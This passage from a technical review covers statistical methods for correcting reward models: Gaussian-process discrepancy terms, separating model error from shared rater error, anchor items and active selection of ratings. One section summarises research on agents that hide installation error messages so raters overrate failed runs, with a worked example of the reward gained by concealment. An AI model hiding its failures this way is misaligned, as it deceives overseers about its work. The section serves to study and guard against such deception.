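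| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

A linear reward can favour only the fastest or slowest shots and the widest angles, so it could not favour a target in the middle. The differences between the first method and the others were statistically significant, but the accuracy figures come from only 50 test comparisons. Fifteen answers were enough to learn something useful partly because the reward depended on two numbers and partly because of how the researchers chose the questions.

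Far from all its data, Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian process predicts the same reward for every movement. A Gaussian process on the residual instead predicts no correction there, so the reward model's score is left unchanged. If a reward model scores two answers 8 and 3, and nobody has rated anything similar, the corrected rewards are also 8 and 3, whereas a model of the whole reward would give both answers the same reward. The residual model therefore needs ratings only to learn where the reward model is wrong.

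The residual model is mathematically equivalent to a Gaussian process for the whole reward with prior mean f(x,θ). For large datasets, Bıyık and colleagues similarly suggest using some of the data to form the prior mean and training the Gaussian process on the rest. A reward model trained on earlier comparisons is a prior mean of this kind. But its mistakes also become part of the prior, and they remain wherever there are no ratings nearby.

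### Correcting AI classifiers

Zhang and colleagues apply the residual idea to AI systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a text is hateful. Their method, CARE, converts the AI's probability to an unbounded scale and places a Gaussian process on the difference between the human and AI values on that scale. The prior mean is a linear function of the features, so it can account for errors that occur throughout the dataset. The kernel combines a measure of similarity with the AI's stated confidence. They fit the model with expectation propagation or the Laplace approximation because the labels are binary.

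CARE sends uncertain cases to a person and learns from the answers. It was tested with eight existing detectors on 7,838 human-labelled responses from a hate-speech benchmark. It requested labels for 16% to 30% of a stream of 7,054 responses, or roughly 1,100 to 2,100 labels. On the 784 held-out responses, the detectors' error rates ranged from 14.2% to 47.3% before correction and from 10.8% to 14.6% after it.

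The weakest detectors improved most, and all eight ended with similar accuracy. Much of that accuracy may therefore come from the labels and features rather than the original detector. A Gaussian process trained on the same labels without any detector would show how much the detectors contributed.

A test on driving scenarios gives clearer evidence that errors can be local. A simple simulation served as the predictor, and a more detailed one stood in for the human. In the two groups of scenarios where the simple simulation came within a second of a collision, the correction reduced the error rate from about 37% to 14% or 15%. In the group where the simple simulation had made the fewest errors, the rate stayed at 6.1%. On a robot-safety task, the Gaussian process learned faster than a linear correction, but the two performed equally well in the end.

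These results apply only partly to reward models. Zhang and colleagues study classifiers with binary labels, while a reward model has to rank many good answers by small differences. They also assume that the human label is correct, but an ordinary rating may be wrong.

### Joining automated scores to human ratings

Some researchers model the automated score as a second unknown function instead of subtracting it. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions* (Chen and Tong, 2026) considers a search for the best option when human evaluations are hard to obtain and model predictions are easy to obtain. It models the true reward and the prediction as a joint Gaussian process, in which the two functions have the same kernel and a correlation c. Predictions at many inputs reveal the prediction function and, because the two functions are correlated, also give some information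 about the true reward.

The gain depends on the correlation c. If the predictions are known everywhere, the variance of the true reward is multiplied by 1 − c². A correlation of 0.8 therefore reduces the standard deviation by 40%, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 13%.

A developer can compute a reward model's score for any output, so this condition holds. If both functions have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the joint model implies that the target reward is c·f(x,θ) plus an independent Gaussian process with variance 1 − c². This is Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation with the multiplier ρ equal to c. If the developer subtracts the raw score instead, the residual has variance 2(1 − c). At a correlation of c = 0.8, this is 0.40, slightly more than the 0.36 that remains when the score is first multiplied by c. At 0.5 it is 1, so the residual is as hard to learn as the reward itself,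 and below 0.5 it is harder. Shrinking a weak reward model's scores before subtracting them avoids this problem.

Chen and Tong assume one correlation for all inputs, but a reward model might be reliable on recipes and poor on legal advice. They simulated a case where the predictions moved in the opposite direction to the true reward in one region. Their method still concentrated its search near the true optimum, while a simpler way of adding the predictions kept searching the region where the predicted reward was high.

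The correlation can also be estimated from data. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (2024) combines a score for candidate translations that takes little compute with one that takes more. It estimates the covariance between the two scoring functions from a validation set where every candidate has both scores. Both scores are automated, but the same calculation would work with human ratings in place of the score that takes more compute. The developer would need enough outputs with both a score and a rating to estimate the covariance, and noise in the ratings would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

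## What can ratings identify, and what can they not?

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind being collected would determine it. Fifty ratings may give only a rough estimate of an identifiable quantity, but more ratings will improve it. If a quantity is not identifiable, two different values of it predict exactly the same data, so choosing between them requires other information.

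The discrepancy model has two problems of this kind. The parameters θ and the discrepancy δ can substitute for each other, and so can δ and the raters' shared error b. Confusing θ with δ does little harm to a developer who only wants a corrected reward near the rated outputs, but confusing δ with b makes the corrected reward wrong.

### How the discrepancy can absorb the parameters

Suppose that θ₁ and δ₁ fit the data. For any other parameter value θ₂, let

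δ₂(x) = δ₁(x) + f(x,θ₁) − f(x,θ₂).

If f(x,θ₂) + δ₂(x) equals f(x,θ₁) + δ₁(x) at every input, then θ₂ and δ₂ fit the data as well as θ₁ and δ₁ do. A Gaussian process is flexible enough to represent most functions like δ₂, so the data alone cannot rule out θ₂.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied a simple machine whose true efficiency β is 0.65. If the model is fitted without a discrepancy term, the estimate of β approaches 0.565 because the model ignores friction. Either value reproduces the machine's real output exactly when combined with the right discrepancy term.

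| Effort | Real output | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 1.70 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.09 |

The usual Gaussian process prior has a mean of zero, so it makes small discrepancies more probable than large ones. The discrepancy for the true β is always negative and reaches −0.43, while the one for the wrong β stays within 0.1 of zero. The prior therefore favours the wrong β, which is why Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's range of plausible values missed the true value of 0.65 even though their model included a discrepancy term.

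Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019) state in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* that the method recovers the true parameters only when there is no discrepancy, or when the discrepancy averages zero over the inputs and does not depend on θ. Friction fails this condition because it only ever reduces the output.

Rui Tuo and Jeff Wu proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions, Kennedy and O'Hagan's estimate converges, as data accumulate, to the θ that gives the discrepancy the smallest norm. The norm is a measure of size that depends on the kernel and penalises functions that vary quickly. Two statisticians with unlimited data from the same experiment could therefore settle on different values of θ because they chose different kernels, which makes the estimator inconsistent in the statistical sense.

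### Why prediction is more reliable

Tuo and Wu's later paper, *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model*, shows that predictions do not suffer in the same way. For observations without noise, the prediction error at any point in the region is at most

C · hᵛ · (norm of the discrepancy).

Here h is the fill distance, the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest observation. The number v, which is at least 1, describes how smooth the discrepancy is assumed to be under the kernel, and C is a constant. As observations fill the region, h and the error both shrink to zero, whatever the value of θ. Tuo and Wu prove a similar result for noisy observations at random points.

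Refitting θ can lower the error bound by a constant factor if the remaining discrepancy has a smaller norm, but it doesn't make the error shrink faster as h falls. For a reward model, this suggests that a better starting model reduces the error at every sample size but doesn't remove the need for coverage.

Coverage is hard to achieve in many dimensions. Halving the fill distance takes roughly twice as many points on a line and four times as many on a plane. In the 32 dimensions to which Zhang and colleagues reduced their embeddings, it takes about four billion times as many. Real texts may occupy a much smaller part of that space, but a few hundred ratings will still leave large gaps.

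The theorems apply only within the range of the observations. At an effort of 6, well beyond the readings between 0.1 and 4, a Gaussian process with a short length-scale predicts almost no discrepancy. The model then predicts an output of about 3.4 with the wrong β and 3.9 with the true one, while the machine's actual output is 3.0. The true β gives the worse prediction because the discrepancy term no longer accounts for friction. But if an engineer removed the friction, the output would be 3.9, which the model would predict only with the true β.

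Keeping θ fixed avoids the confusion between θ and δ, but the same ambiguity remains for unrated outputs. If fifty ratings of coding answers show that the reward model overvalues length, they cannot show whether it does so on every subject, which is an error in θ, or only for code, which is a local discrepancy. Both explanations give the same corrected rewards for coding answers but can rank medical answers differently.

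### Remedies for the parameters

One remedy is to build knowledge about the discrepancy, δ, into its prior. Friction hardly matters when the machine does almost no work, so δ should have a slope of zero at zero effort. β must then account for the whole rise in real output near zero, which is 0.65 units per unit of effort. With precise readings at low effort, this assumption identifies β. According to Woody and colleagues, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan concluded that modellers can reduce the bias only if they know the form of the discrepancy in advance. No physical law like that of friction describes a reward model's error, but a developer might know that the model is accurate on arithmetic questions with an answer key, and set δ close to zero for those questions.

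Woody and colleagues leave out the discrepancy δ when they want to estimate physical parameters. They choose a loss function, such as squared error, and weight the prior for θ by exp(−w × loss), where w sets how much the data count. This clearly defines θ as the value that minimises the expected loss. But the right w depends on the size and smoothness of the discrepancy, so the developer still needs assumptions about both.

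Another approach defines the confusion away. Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, takes the best θ to be the one that minimises the average squared difference between the simulator and reality. At that minimum, a small change in θ cannot improve the fit, so the discrepancy must satisfy

∫ δ(x) · ∂f(x,θ)/∂θ dx = 0.

In other words, δ is orthogonal to every change that adjusting θ could produce. Tuo enforces this by projecting the kernel, which removes those directions from the Gaussian process. The resulting estimate of θ converges to the best-fitting value, and no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

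For the machine, the derivative of βx with respect to β is x, so the condition is ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0. This gives a β of about 0.57 over efforts from 0 to 4 and about 0.53 over efforts from 2 to 6, close to the values fitted without a discrepancy term. The projected method therefore gives a definite β, but this β is not the physical efficiency and it changes with the range of inputs.

Orthogonality also fails when there are far more parameters than ratings. With a billion parameters and a hundred ratings, a small change in θ can usually reproduce any pattern of corrections, which leaves nothing for the discrepancy δ to account for. Orthogonality is more useful if the developer refits only the multiplier and constant that convert scores to the rating scale. It then requires that δ average zero over the chosen outputs and be uncorrelated with the reward model's score.

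*Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (Myhill, Martinez and Russcher, 2026) combines orthogonality with shrinkage. The method starts from an expert's best estimate of θ and adds a correction that may vary with x. A strong prior keeps this correction near zero unless the data support a change, and a separate discrepancy term represents the remaining model error. Keeping a reward model's θ at its trained value is the extreme case, in which the prior allows no correction.

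Tests on artificial data with a known discrepancy, δ(x) = cos(x), compared the method with Kennedy and O'Hagan's. The errors reported here are the typical error divided by the signal's range. With constant parameters, the error in δ was 1.3 for the new method and 0.2 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's. When the parameters varied with x, the errors were 1.2 and 0.53 respectively. Guessing that δ is zero everywhere would give an error of about 0.36.

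The best estimates in these tests were also poor. Myhill and colleagues set both parameters to 1, but the true values in the test with constant parameters were 1.5 and 1.75. They argue that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method overfitted the observations and estimated the parameters badly, but acknowledge that their own method has not fully solved the identification problem. The results give little reason to prefer their method for recovering a discrepancy.

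In *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026) predict the binding energies of atomic nuclei. They make the discrepancy δ a function of two quantities that the simulator computes along the way, both related to electrical repulsion, instead of the numbers of protons and neutrons. They also penalise large discrepancies, so that δ does not account for what the physical model could explain. In a reward model, the closest equivalent of these intermediate quantities would be the values it computes internally.

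They fitted the model to 75 nuclei and tested it on 885. The typical error was 1.59 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with 1.82 for the simulator without a discrepancy term. When they fitted the simulator first and the discrepancy afterwards, using the same two quantities, the error was 1.80, so nearly all the improvement appeared only when they fitted the two together. They did not test a joint fit in which δ depended on the numbers of protons and neutrons, so it is unclear how much the intermediate quantities contributed.

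This result is mildly discouraging for a developer who fixes θ and then fits δ. However, the nuclear model has 12 adjustable parameters, and fitting billions of parameters jointly is not a practical alternative. Yuchi and colleagues also concede that, on a problem like the simple machine, their method would favour parameters that match the data over the correct ones.

### Why ratings cannot separate discrepancy from rater error

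For the second problem, suppose θ is fixed and known. A rating is y = f(x,θ) + δ(x) + b(x) + u_j + ε. For any function c(x), replace δ with δ + c and b with b − c. Then

(δ(x) + c(x)) + (b(x) − c(x)) = δ(x) + b(x),

so every possible set of ratings has the same probability as before. Ratings therefore determine at most the sum δ + b, however many people give them.

Average rater severity has the same problem. Ratings can show that one person is half a point harsher than another, but if everyone is a point too harsh, the ratings look the same as they would with a constant shared error of −1. The model avoids this ambiguity by defining u_j relative to the other raters, which puts any common harshness into b.

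Unlike the confusion between θ and δ, this one affects predictions even where ratings are dense, because the ratings identify f + δ + b instead of f + δ.

A developer can give b its own Gaussian process prior, but the prior then determines how the sum is divided between δ and b. Suppose δ and b have the same kernel shape, with variances τ_δ² and τ_b². Once unlimited ratings have revealed the sum, the share attributed to δ is τ_δ²/(τ_δ² + τ_b²), and the remaining variance of δ is τ_δ²τ_b²/(τ_δ² + τ_b²).

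The same ratings can give different corrections, depending on what the developer assumes about b. For example, an answer's mean rating might be two points below the reward model's score. If both variances are 1, the estimated correction is −1 with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the developer trusts the raters more and sets τ_b to 0.5, the correction is −1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the developer leaves b out of the model, the correction is −2 with no uncertainty.

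Including b is still useful because it keeps the remaining uncertainty from shrinking to zero as ratings accumulate. Using different kernels for δ and b can also help separate them. For example, if rater error depends only on an answer's length, a pattern unrelated to length must belong to δ. But the ratings cannot confirm that rater error depends only on length, so the developer has to assume it.

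### A lower bound on queries

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many comparisons a developer needs, when feedback may be biased, to tell apart two worlds whose rewards differ only on hard inputs. These make up a fraction α of all inputs, and on them raters favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Let γ be the average reward a developer loses by using the best policy for the wrong world. The paper's bound is that, after n queries, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

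(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε), or about 8ε² when ε is small.

If 1% of inputs are hard and ε is 0.05, the developer needs about 4,600 queries before the loss can fall to a tenth of γ. Rarer hard inputs or a smaller ε require more queries.

However, the bound does not describe biased feedback well. Suppose a hard question has two possible answers, A and B, and ε is 0.05. In one world, A is better, and raters choose it 55% of the time. In the other, B is better, but raters still choose A 55% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so δ and b are again confused, and no number of queries can tell the worlds apart.

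The proof instead compares labels that favour A 55% of the time in one world and 45% in the other. That difference exists if the raters lean towards the better answer in both worlds. The exponential term therefore describes feedback that is weak but correct on average. If the feedback is biased, the lower bound still holds but is much too low, because the loss never falls to zero.

Gaikwad proposes an oracle that flags the hard inputs, so that the developer can concentrate labels on them. With the numbers above, the paper's procedure would find about 460 hard inputs among 46,000 and decide by majority vote. An oracle that caught only half of the hard inputs would double the number of inputs to search. The oracle saves labels on easy inputs, but the two results don't show that it reduces the number of inputs to search, because that number depends on α and ε in the same way as in the lower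 bound.

A flag is enough for faint feedback but not for biased feedback, because it shows where raters may be wrong but not whether they are. In the example with A and B, the developer also needs a reliable verdict on which answer is better. One verdict on a hard input would be enough to tell which world is the actual one, because only two are possible and they disagree in the same way on every hard input.

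Real rater errors vary from one input to the next, so a developer would need many such verdicts. Raters in the construction also choose at random on all easy inputs, whereas real raters usually do best on those. The working paper describes simulations, but its figures are still placeholders.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some shared errors arise because every rater lacks the same information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages. A person who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent left the system untouched or hid the error from a failed installation.

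Lang and colleagues model a rater's beliefs with a matrix B. Each row corresponds to one observation the rater might make, and gives the probability the rater then assigns to each possible sequence of events. If G lists the true value of each sequence, the rater judges each observation by its entry in B·G, which is the average value of the sequences under those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when each sequence always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this apparent value, up to a constant. The difference between the apparent and true values is an error that raters share.

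Suppose, in a variation on the example, that a successful installation also leaves a clean log. A working installation deserves a 9 and a failed one a 1, and raters who see a clean log believe there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. They give it 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, which is 6.4 points too high for a hidden failure and 1.6 too low for a working installation. A failure with a visible error message gets a 1, so the agent can gain 6.4 points by hiding the message.

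Lang and colleagues show that a policy trained to maximise apparent value, if it is not truly optimal, has at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes its results look better than they are. The second is overjustification, in which it gives up real value to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the output with very detailed logs.

If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, their errors would average out for that policy. But training changes the policy. Raters who learned from an early version that clean logs usually mean success will overrate a later version that hides its failures.

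A developer who knows the raters' beliefs can try to infer the true values from their ratings. In the example, the rating for a clean log gives one equation, 7.4 = 0.8S + 0.2H, where S is the value of a working installation and H that of a hidden failure. The true values, S = 9 and H = 1, satisfy it, but so do S = 8 and H = 5. If the developer also knows that a failure is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it, the ratings of visible failures give H = 1, and therefore S = 9.

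More generally, when the raters' beliefs are known, their feedback determines the true values up to a constant and a set of undetectable changes that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. Some settings have no ambiguity beyond the constant, but in others the ambiguity is large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies. Their small experiments suggest that modelling what raters can see may improve performance, but the experiments treat the raters' beliefs as known, and measuring real people's beliefs is much harder.

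An error in the belief model causes an error in the inferred reward. If raters are 90% confident in a clean log and rate it 8.2, a developer who assumes they are 80% confident would conclude that a working installation deserves a 10. This error is modest, but *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that small, specially constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also finds reasonable assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. A rough belief model may therefore be useful, but the developer has to check whether such assumptions hold.

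### Anchor items

A more direct way to separate δ from b is to find the target reward for a few outputs. A technician could test whether the software runs, or an expert could spend an hour checking an answer that ordinary raters judge in a minute. Outputs with such a trusted verdict are anchor items. For an anchor item a, the two unknowns are

δ(a) = r*(a) − f(a,θ) and b(a) = (mean rating of a) − r*(a).

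The mean rating has to come from many people. The padded answer in the earlier example has a target reward of 5, a score of 6 and a mean rating of 7. Its δ is therefore −1 and its b is +2, whereas the correction based on the ratings alone was +1.

An anchor item also gives information about similar outputs, to the extent that errors vary smoothly. For example, δ and b might be independent, each with a variance of 1 and a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1. Even with unlimited ordinary ratings for every output, the uncertainty in δ would then depend on the distance to the nearest anchor.

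| Distance from a single anchor item | Standard deviation of δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| No anchor item | 0.71 |

Anchor items therefore need to cover the full range of subjects, because ordinary ratings cannot substitute for them. A developer with ten thousand ratings across all subjects but anchor items only in mathematics still has little idea how much rater errors bias the reward model on legal advice.

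Fewer anchor items are enough if the shared error has a simple form. If the error is the same for every output, one precise anchor item reveals it. If it rises linearly with output length, one short and one long anchor item determine the line, and a third can test whether the relationship is linear.

The trusted source must measure the target. If a panel of experts shares a preference that is not part of the target, such as a liking for technical language, the correction based on the anchor items will include that preference.

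### A second kind of question

When trusted verdicts are too expensive, a developer can ask raters a second question that is likely to produce different errors. Raters might score an answer's overall quality and separately look for factual mistakes, and the developer would convert both results to the same scale. If raters share an error of b₁ on the first question and b₂ on the second, the average results are δ + b₁ and δ + b₂.

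The difference between these averages is b₁ − b₂, so a large gap shows that the answers to at least one question are biased, but not which one. A bias that affects both questions equally can't be detected either, because adding c(x) to δ and subtracting it from both b₁ and b₂ leaves both averages unchanged. A second question therefore helps only if the developer has reason to believe that its errors differ from the first question's.

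If δ and each question's shared error have a variance of 1, unlimited answers to one question leave a standard deviation of 0.71 in δ, however many raters provide them. Adding a second question whose shared error is independent of the first's reduces this to 0.58, but only to 0.65 if the two errors have a correlation of 0.5.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds a second kind of question for a different purpose. Its reward model predicts an average reward r and a standard deviation s for each response, where s represents disagreement between people. Comparisons cannot determine these two functions, because the choice probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every r, as in the Bradley-Terry model, or multiply every r and s by the same positive number.

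The remedy is to give each response in an extra dataset two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for a higher threshold. The paper calls them anchor labels. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, and q₁ and q₂ the probabilities of exceeding them, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁,

where z₁ and z₂ are the points at which a standard normal curve has areas q₁ and q₂ to the left. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 93.3% and 30.9%. Then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so s is 2 and r is 7.

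These labels fix the level and scale of the reward but don't reveal error that the labellers share. If everyone who supplies them overrates confident answers, the formulas return r* + b. In the experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they were not anchor items, which need trusted verdicts. The thresholds were just percentiles of those judges' scores.

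The anchor labels did improve some results. After training on MultiPref, a set of comparisons on which people often disagreed, a Bradley-Terry model ranked 71.7% of pairs correctly on the benchmark RewardBench. A model with a variance but no anchor labels scored 73.2%, and adding anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised this to 80.4%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher than the model with anchor labels, 59.3% against 58.2%. After training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the model with anchor labels scored highest on both benchmarks.

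Some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the stronger models that supplied the labels, rather than from fixing the level and scale. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same judges' scores would help separate the two explanations. To learn about δ, a developer would need threshold labels from a source more accurate than ordinary raters. Experts could provide them, and might find it quicker to decide whether an answer is acceptable than to give it an exact score.

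## Which outputs should people be asked to rate?

A developer with a million stored answers and a budget for 500 ratings has to decide which answers to send to raters. They could choose at random or use active learning, which scores each answer by how useful its rating is likely to be and selects those with the highest scores. The scoring formula, called an acquisition rule, relies on a model of the reward, so a mistake in that model can distort the choice of answers as well as the predictions.

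### Four acquisition rules

The simplest rule is to select the output with the largest posterior variance, s²(x). In the earlier example with a single rating, that would be the answer three length-scales away. This rule spreads the ratings out, but it treats every output as equally important, including gibberish. It also assumes that the kernel is right.

Expected information gain measures how much a rating should reduce the uncertainty about an unknown quantity. For the parameters θ, it is

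EIG(x) = E[log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x)],

averaged over the plausible values of θ and the ratings they would produce. A rating is informative if knowing θ would make it much easier to predict. For a Gaussian process with normal noise, the information about the function's value at x is

½ log(1 + s²(x)/σ²(x)).

When the noise is the same everywhere, this ranks outputs in the same order as the variance. Otherwise it favours outputs that people rate consistently. If s² is 1, the gain is 0.80 with a noise variance of 0.25 and 0.11 with a noise variance of 4.

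D-optimal design plans a whole set of ratings at once. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, φ(x)ᵀθ. If a share wᵢ of the ratings goes to output i, the design chooses the shares that maximise

log det Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

A D-optimal design minimises both the volume of the region of plausible parameters θ and the largest prediction variance. Suppose 999 cooking questions all have the features (1, 0) and one legal question has (0, 1). The design gives half of the ratings to the legal question, whereas random sampling would give it one in a thousand. That share is sensible if the developer wants to avoid a large error anywhere, but wasteful if legal questions hardly matter.

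A policy-weighted rule selects outputs for rating so as to minimise Σ π(x)s²(x), where π(x) is the probability that the policy produces x. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy has π(x) proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β), where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and β is the weight on the Kullback–Leibler penalty. If β is 1 and two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the best policy is about 20 times as likely to produce an answer that scores 7 as one that scores 4. A standard deviation of 0.5 on the first answer then adds more to the sum than a standard deviation of 1 on the second.

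These weights depend on the reward that the developer is trying to learn. If the model overrates an answer, the answer gets more weight, so a rater will probably see it and expose the error. An underrated answer gets little weight, so its error may never be found. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) studies weights of this kind and shows that an error guarantee can still hold, with a larger constant, when there is a limited mismatch between the weights used for selection and those used for evaluation.

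### Confident and wrong

Suppose a reward model predicts an answer's quality as a linear function of its length, and lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 900 words. The target reward rises smoothly from 5 at 100 words to 8 at 500 words, then falls smoothly back to 5 at 900. The most efficient way to estimate a straight line is to measure its ends, so D-optimal design assigns half the ratings to the shortest answers and half to the longest. After a hundred ratings with a noise standard deviation of 2, the fitted line is flat at about 5.

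| Length | Target reward | Fitted line | Standard deviation from θ | Standard deviation from δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 300 words | 7.25 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 500 words | 8 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The line is furthest from the target at 500 words, where the uncertainty about θ is smallest. A rule based on that uncertainty would keep selecting the shortest and longest answers, and their ratings would keep confirming the line.

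For the last column, the developer holds the line fixed, gives the discrepancy term δ a Gaussian process prior with a variance of 1 and a length-scale of 200 words, and collects another fifty ratings at each end. Answers of 500 words are now the most uncertain, so the largest-variance rule selects them first. The discrepancy term allows for an error there because nobody has rated similar answers, not because the ratings are evidence of one. The kernel determines which answers count as similar. With a length-scale of 800 words, the standard deviation at 500 words would be 0.28, about the same as at the ends.

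Random sampling would have served the straight-line model better. The line would have been flat at about 7, with a typical error of 0.9 points instead of 2.2. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain such losses by splitting the average squared error into three terms. If f̂ is the fitted model and f̄ the best model of the same form, then

E[(f̂ − r*)²] = E[(f̄ − r*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − r*)(f̂ − f̄)].

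In the example, f̄ is constant at 7, and the three terms are 0.8, 4.0 and 0. No choice of outputs can reduce the first term, but the second comes from using the D-optimal design. The third is often nonzero in more complicated models, and it can increase or decrease the total.

Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the largest ratio of an output's frequency in use to its frequency among the rated outputs. Since the D-optimal design never selects a 500-word answer, this ratio is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error.

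The proposed rule multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. The first favours samples that resemble the outputs the model will face, and the second favours inputs where the model's prediction differs from that of a second model, trained to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first. The tests used deliberately wrong models on three problems: fitting a line to a curve, locating sound sources and timing blood samples. On all three, models trained on the rule's samples predicted better than those trained on samples chosen at random or by information gain alone. On the last two, the rule also chose the least representative samples, so resemblance to the test distribution cannot fully explain the improvement. None of the tests involved a language model.

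Ratings chosen to learn θ can also be useful for learning δ. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) examines a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep updated to match a physical system. Most of the experiments selected to learn the physical parameters also helped to estimate the discrepancy, but some gradually made the discrepancy larger. The paper therefore separately estimates how informative each experiment is about the discrepancy.

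Shared rater error also complicates the choice, because an ordinary rating measures the sum δ + b. Suppose δ and b each have a variance of 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. An ordinary rating then carries 1.10 units of information about the sum but only 0.29 about δ, while a trusted verdict with the same noise carries 0.80 about δ. A rule that scores ordinary ratings by their information about the sum therefore overstates their information about δ nearly fourfold.

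### Choosing comparisons for a biased judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge because it is cheaper than human raters, but its judgments may be systematically biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which comparisons to send to such a judge when a small set of human labels is also available. A similar problem arises when combining ratings from ordinary raters with ratings from a few experts.

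For a comparison z between answers A and B, let q(z) be the probability that the judge prefers A, and p*(z) the probability that a person from the target population does. Du and colleagues define the judge discrepancy as

D(z) = q(z) − p*(z).

It corresponds to the shared rater error b, not to the reward model's error δ, because it is an error in the labels.

Probability calibration, which makes stated probabilities match observed frequencies, does not necessarily remove a judge's systematic error. Suppose a judge gives output A a 70% chance of being preferred in every comparison, and half the comparisons are mathematics and half are essays. People prefer A in 60% of the mathematics comparisons and 80% of the essay comparisons, so the judge is calibrated overall. But if an acquisition rule selects nine mathematics comparisons for every essay comparison, the judge overstates the preference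 for A by eight percentage points on average.

The errors that matter most are those that line up with the reward model's features. Let X(z) be the difference between the two answers' features, and let ω(z) be the frequency of z among the selected comparisons divided by its original frequency. The average of D(z)X(z) over the selected comparisons is then

E[D(z)X(z)] + E[(ω(z) − 1)D(z)X(z)],

where both averages run over the original comparisons. Calibration does not guarantee that the first term is zero. In the example, a feature that marks the subject would already pick up the opposite errors on mathematics and essays. Selection adds the second term, so a judge whose errors were harmless on the original mix can mislead the reward model on the new one.

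Du and colleagues therefore estimate the human reward and the judge's deviation together. They model the human log-odds of preferring A as X(z)ᵀθ and the judge's as X(z)ᵀθ + W(z)ᵀa. The features W(z) describe how the judge tends to deviate, and come from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge labelled. The information about θ that remains after allowing for the unknown a is

I_eff = A − C N⁻¹ Cᵀ.

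A is the information about θ if the deviation were known, N is the information about the deviation, and C measures how much the two overlap. If θ and the deviation are each a single parameter, with A = N = 1 and C = 0.9, only 0.19 of the information about θ remains.

Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), selects the comparisons that minimise

½ tr(G · I_eff⁻¹).

The matrix G gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy's behaviour, so the rule combines policy weighting with an allowance for bias. Du and colleagues prove that this quantity is the lowest achievable worst-case loss in large samples and for parameters near the assumed values, and they construct an estimator that attains it.

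The proof treats W as known. When W has to be learned, errors in the estimate add to the loss and can reverse the ranking of the rules. In a simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, NAOD did worse than the same rule without the bias adjustment when there were few earlier comparisons to learn W from. The two did about equally well when the earlier sample was as large as the new judge sample, and NAOD did better when the earlier sample was twice as large.

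The main experiment used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and 17 language models as judges. Du and colleagues tested 15 combinations of label budgets, ranging from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each combination on 15 random splits of the data. Regret in the table measures how much worse the resulting policy is than one based on a reference reward model fitted to separate human comparisons.

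| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| PA D-opt, a variant of D-optimal design | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| NAOD's rule without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy, which favours uncertain outcomes | 13.42 | 57.10% |
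| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |

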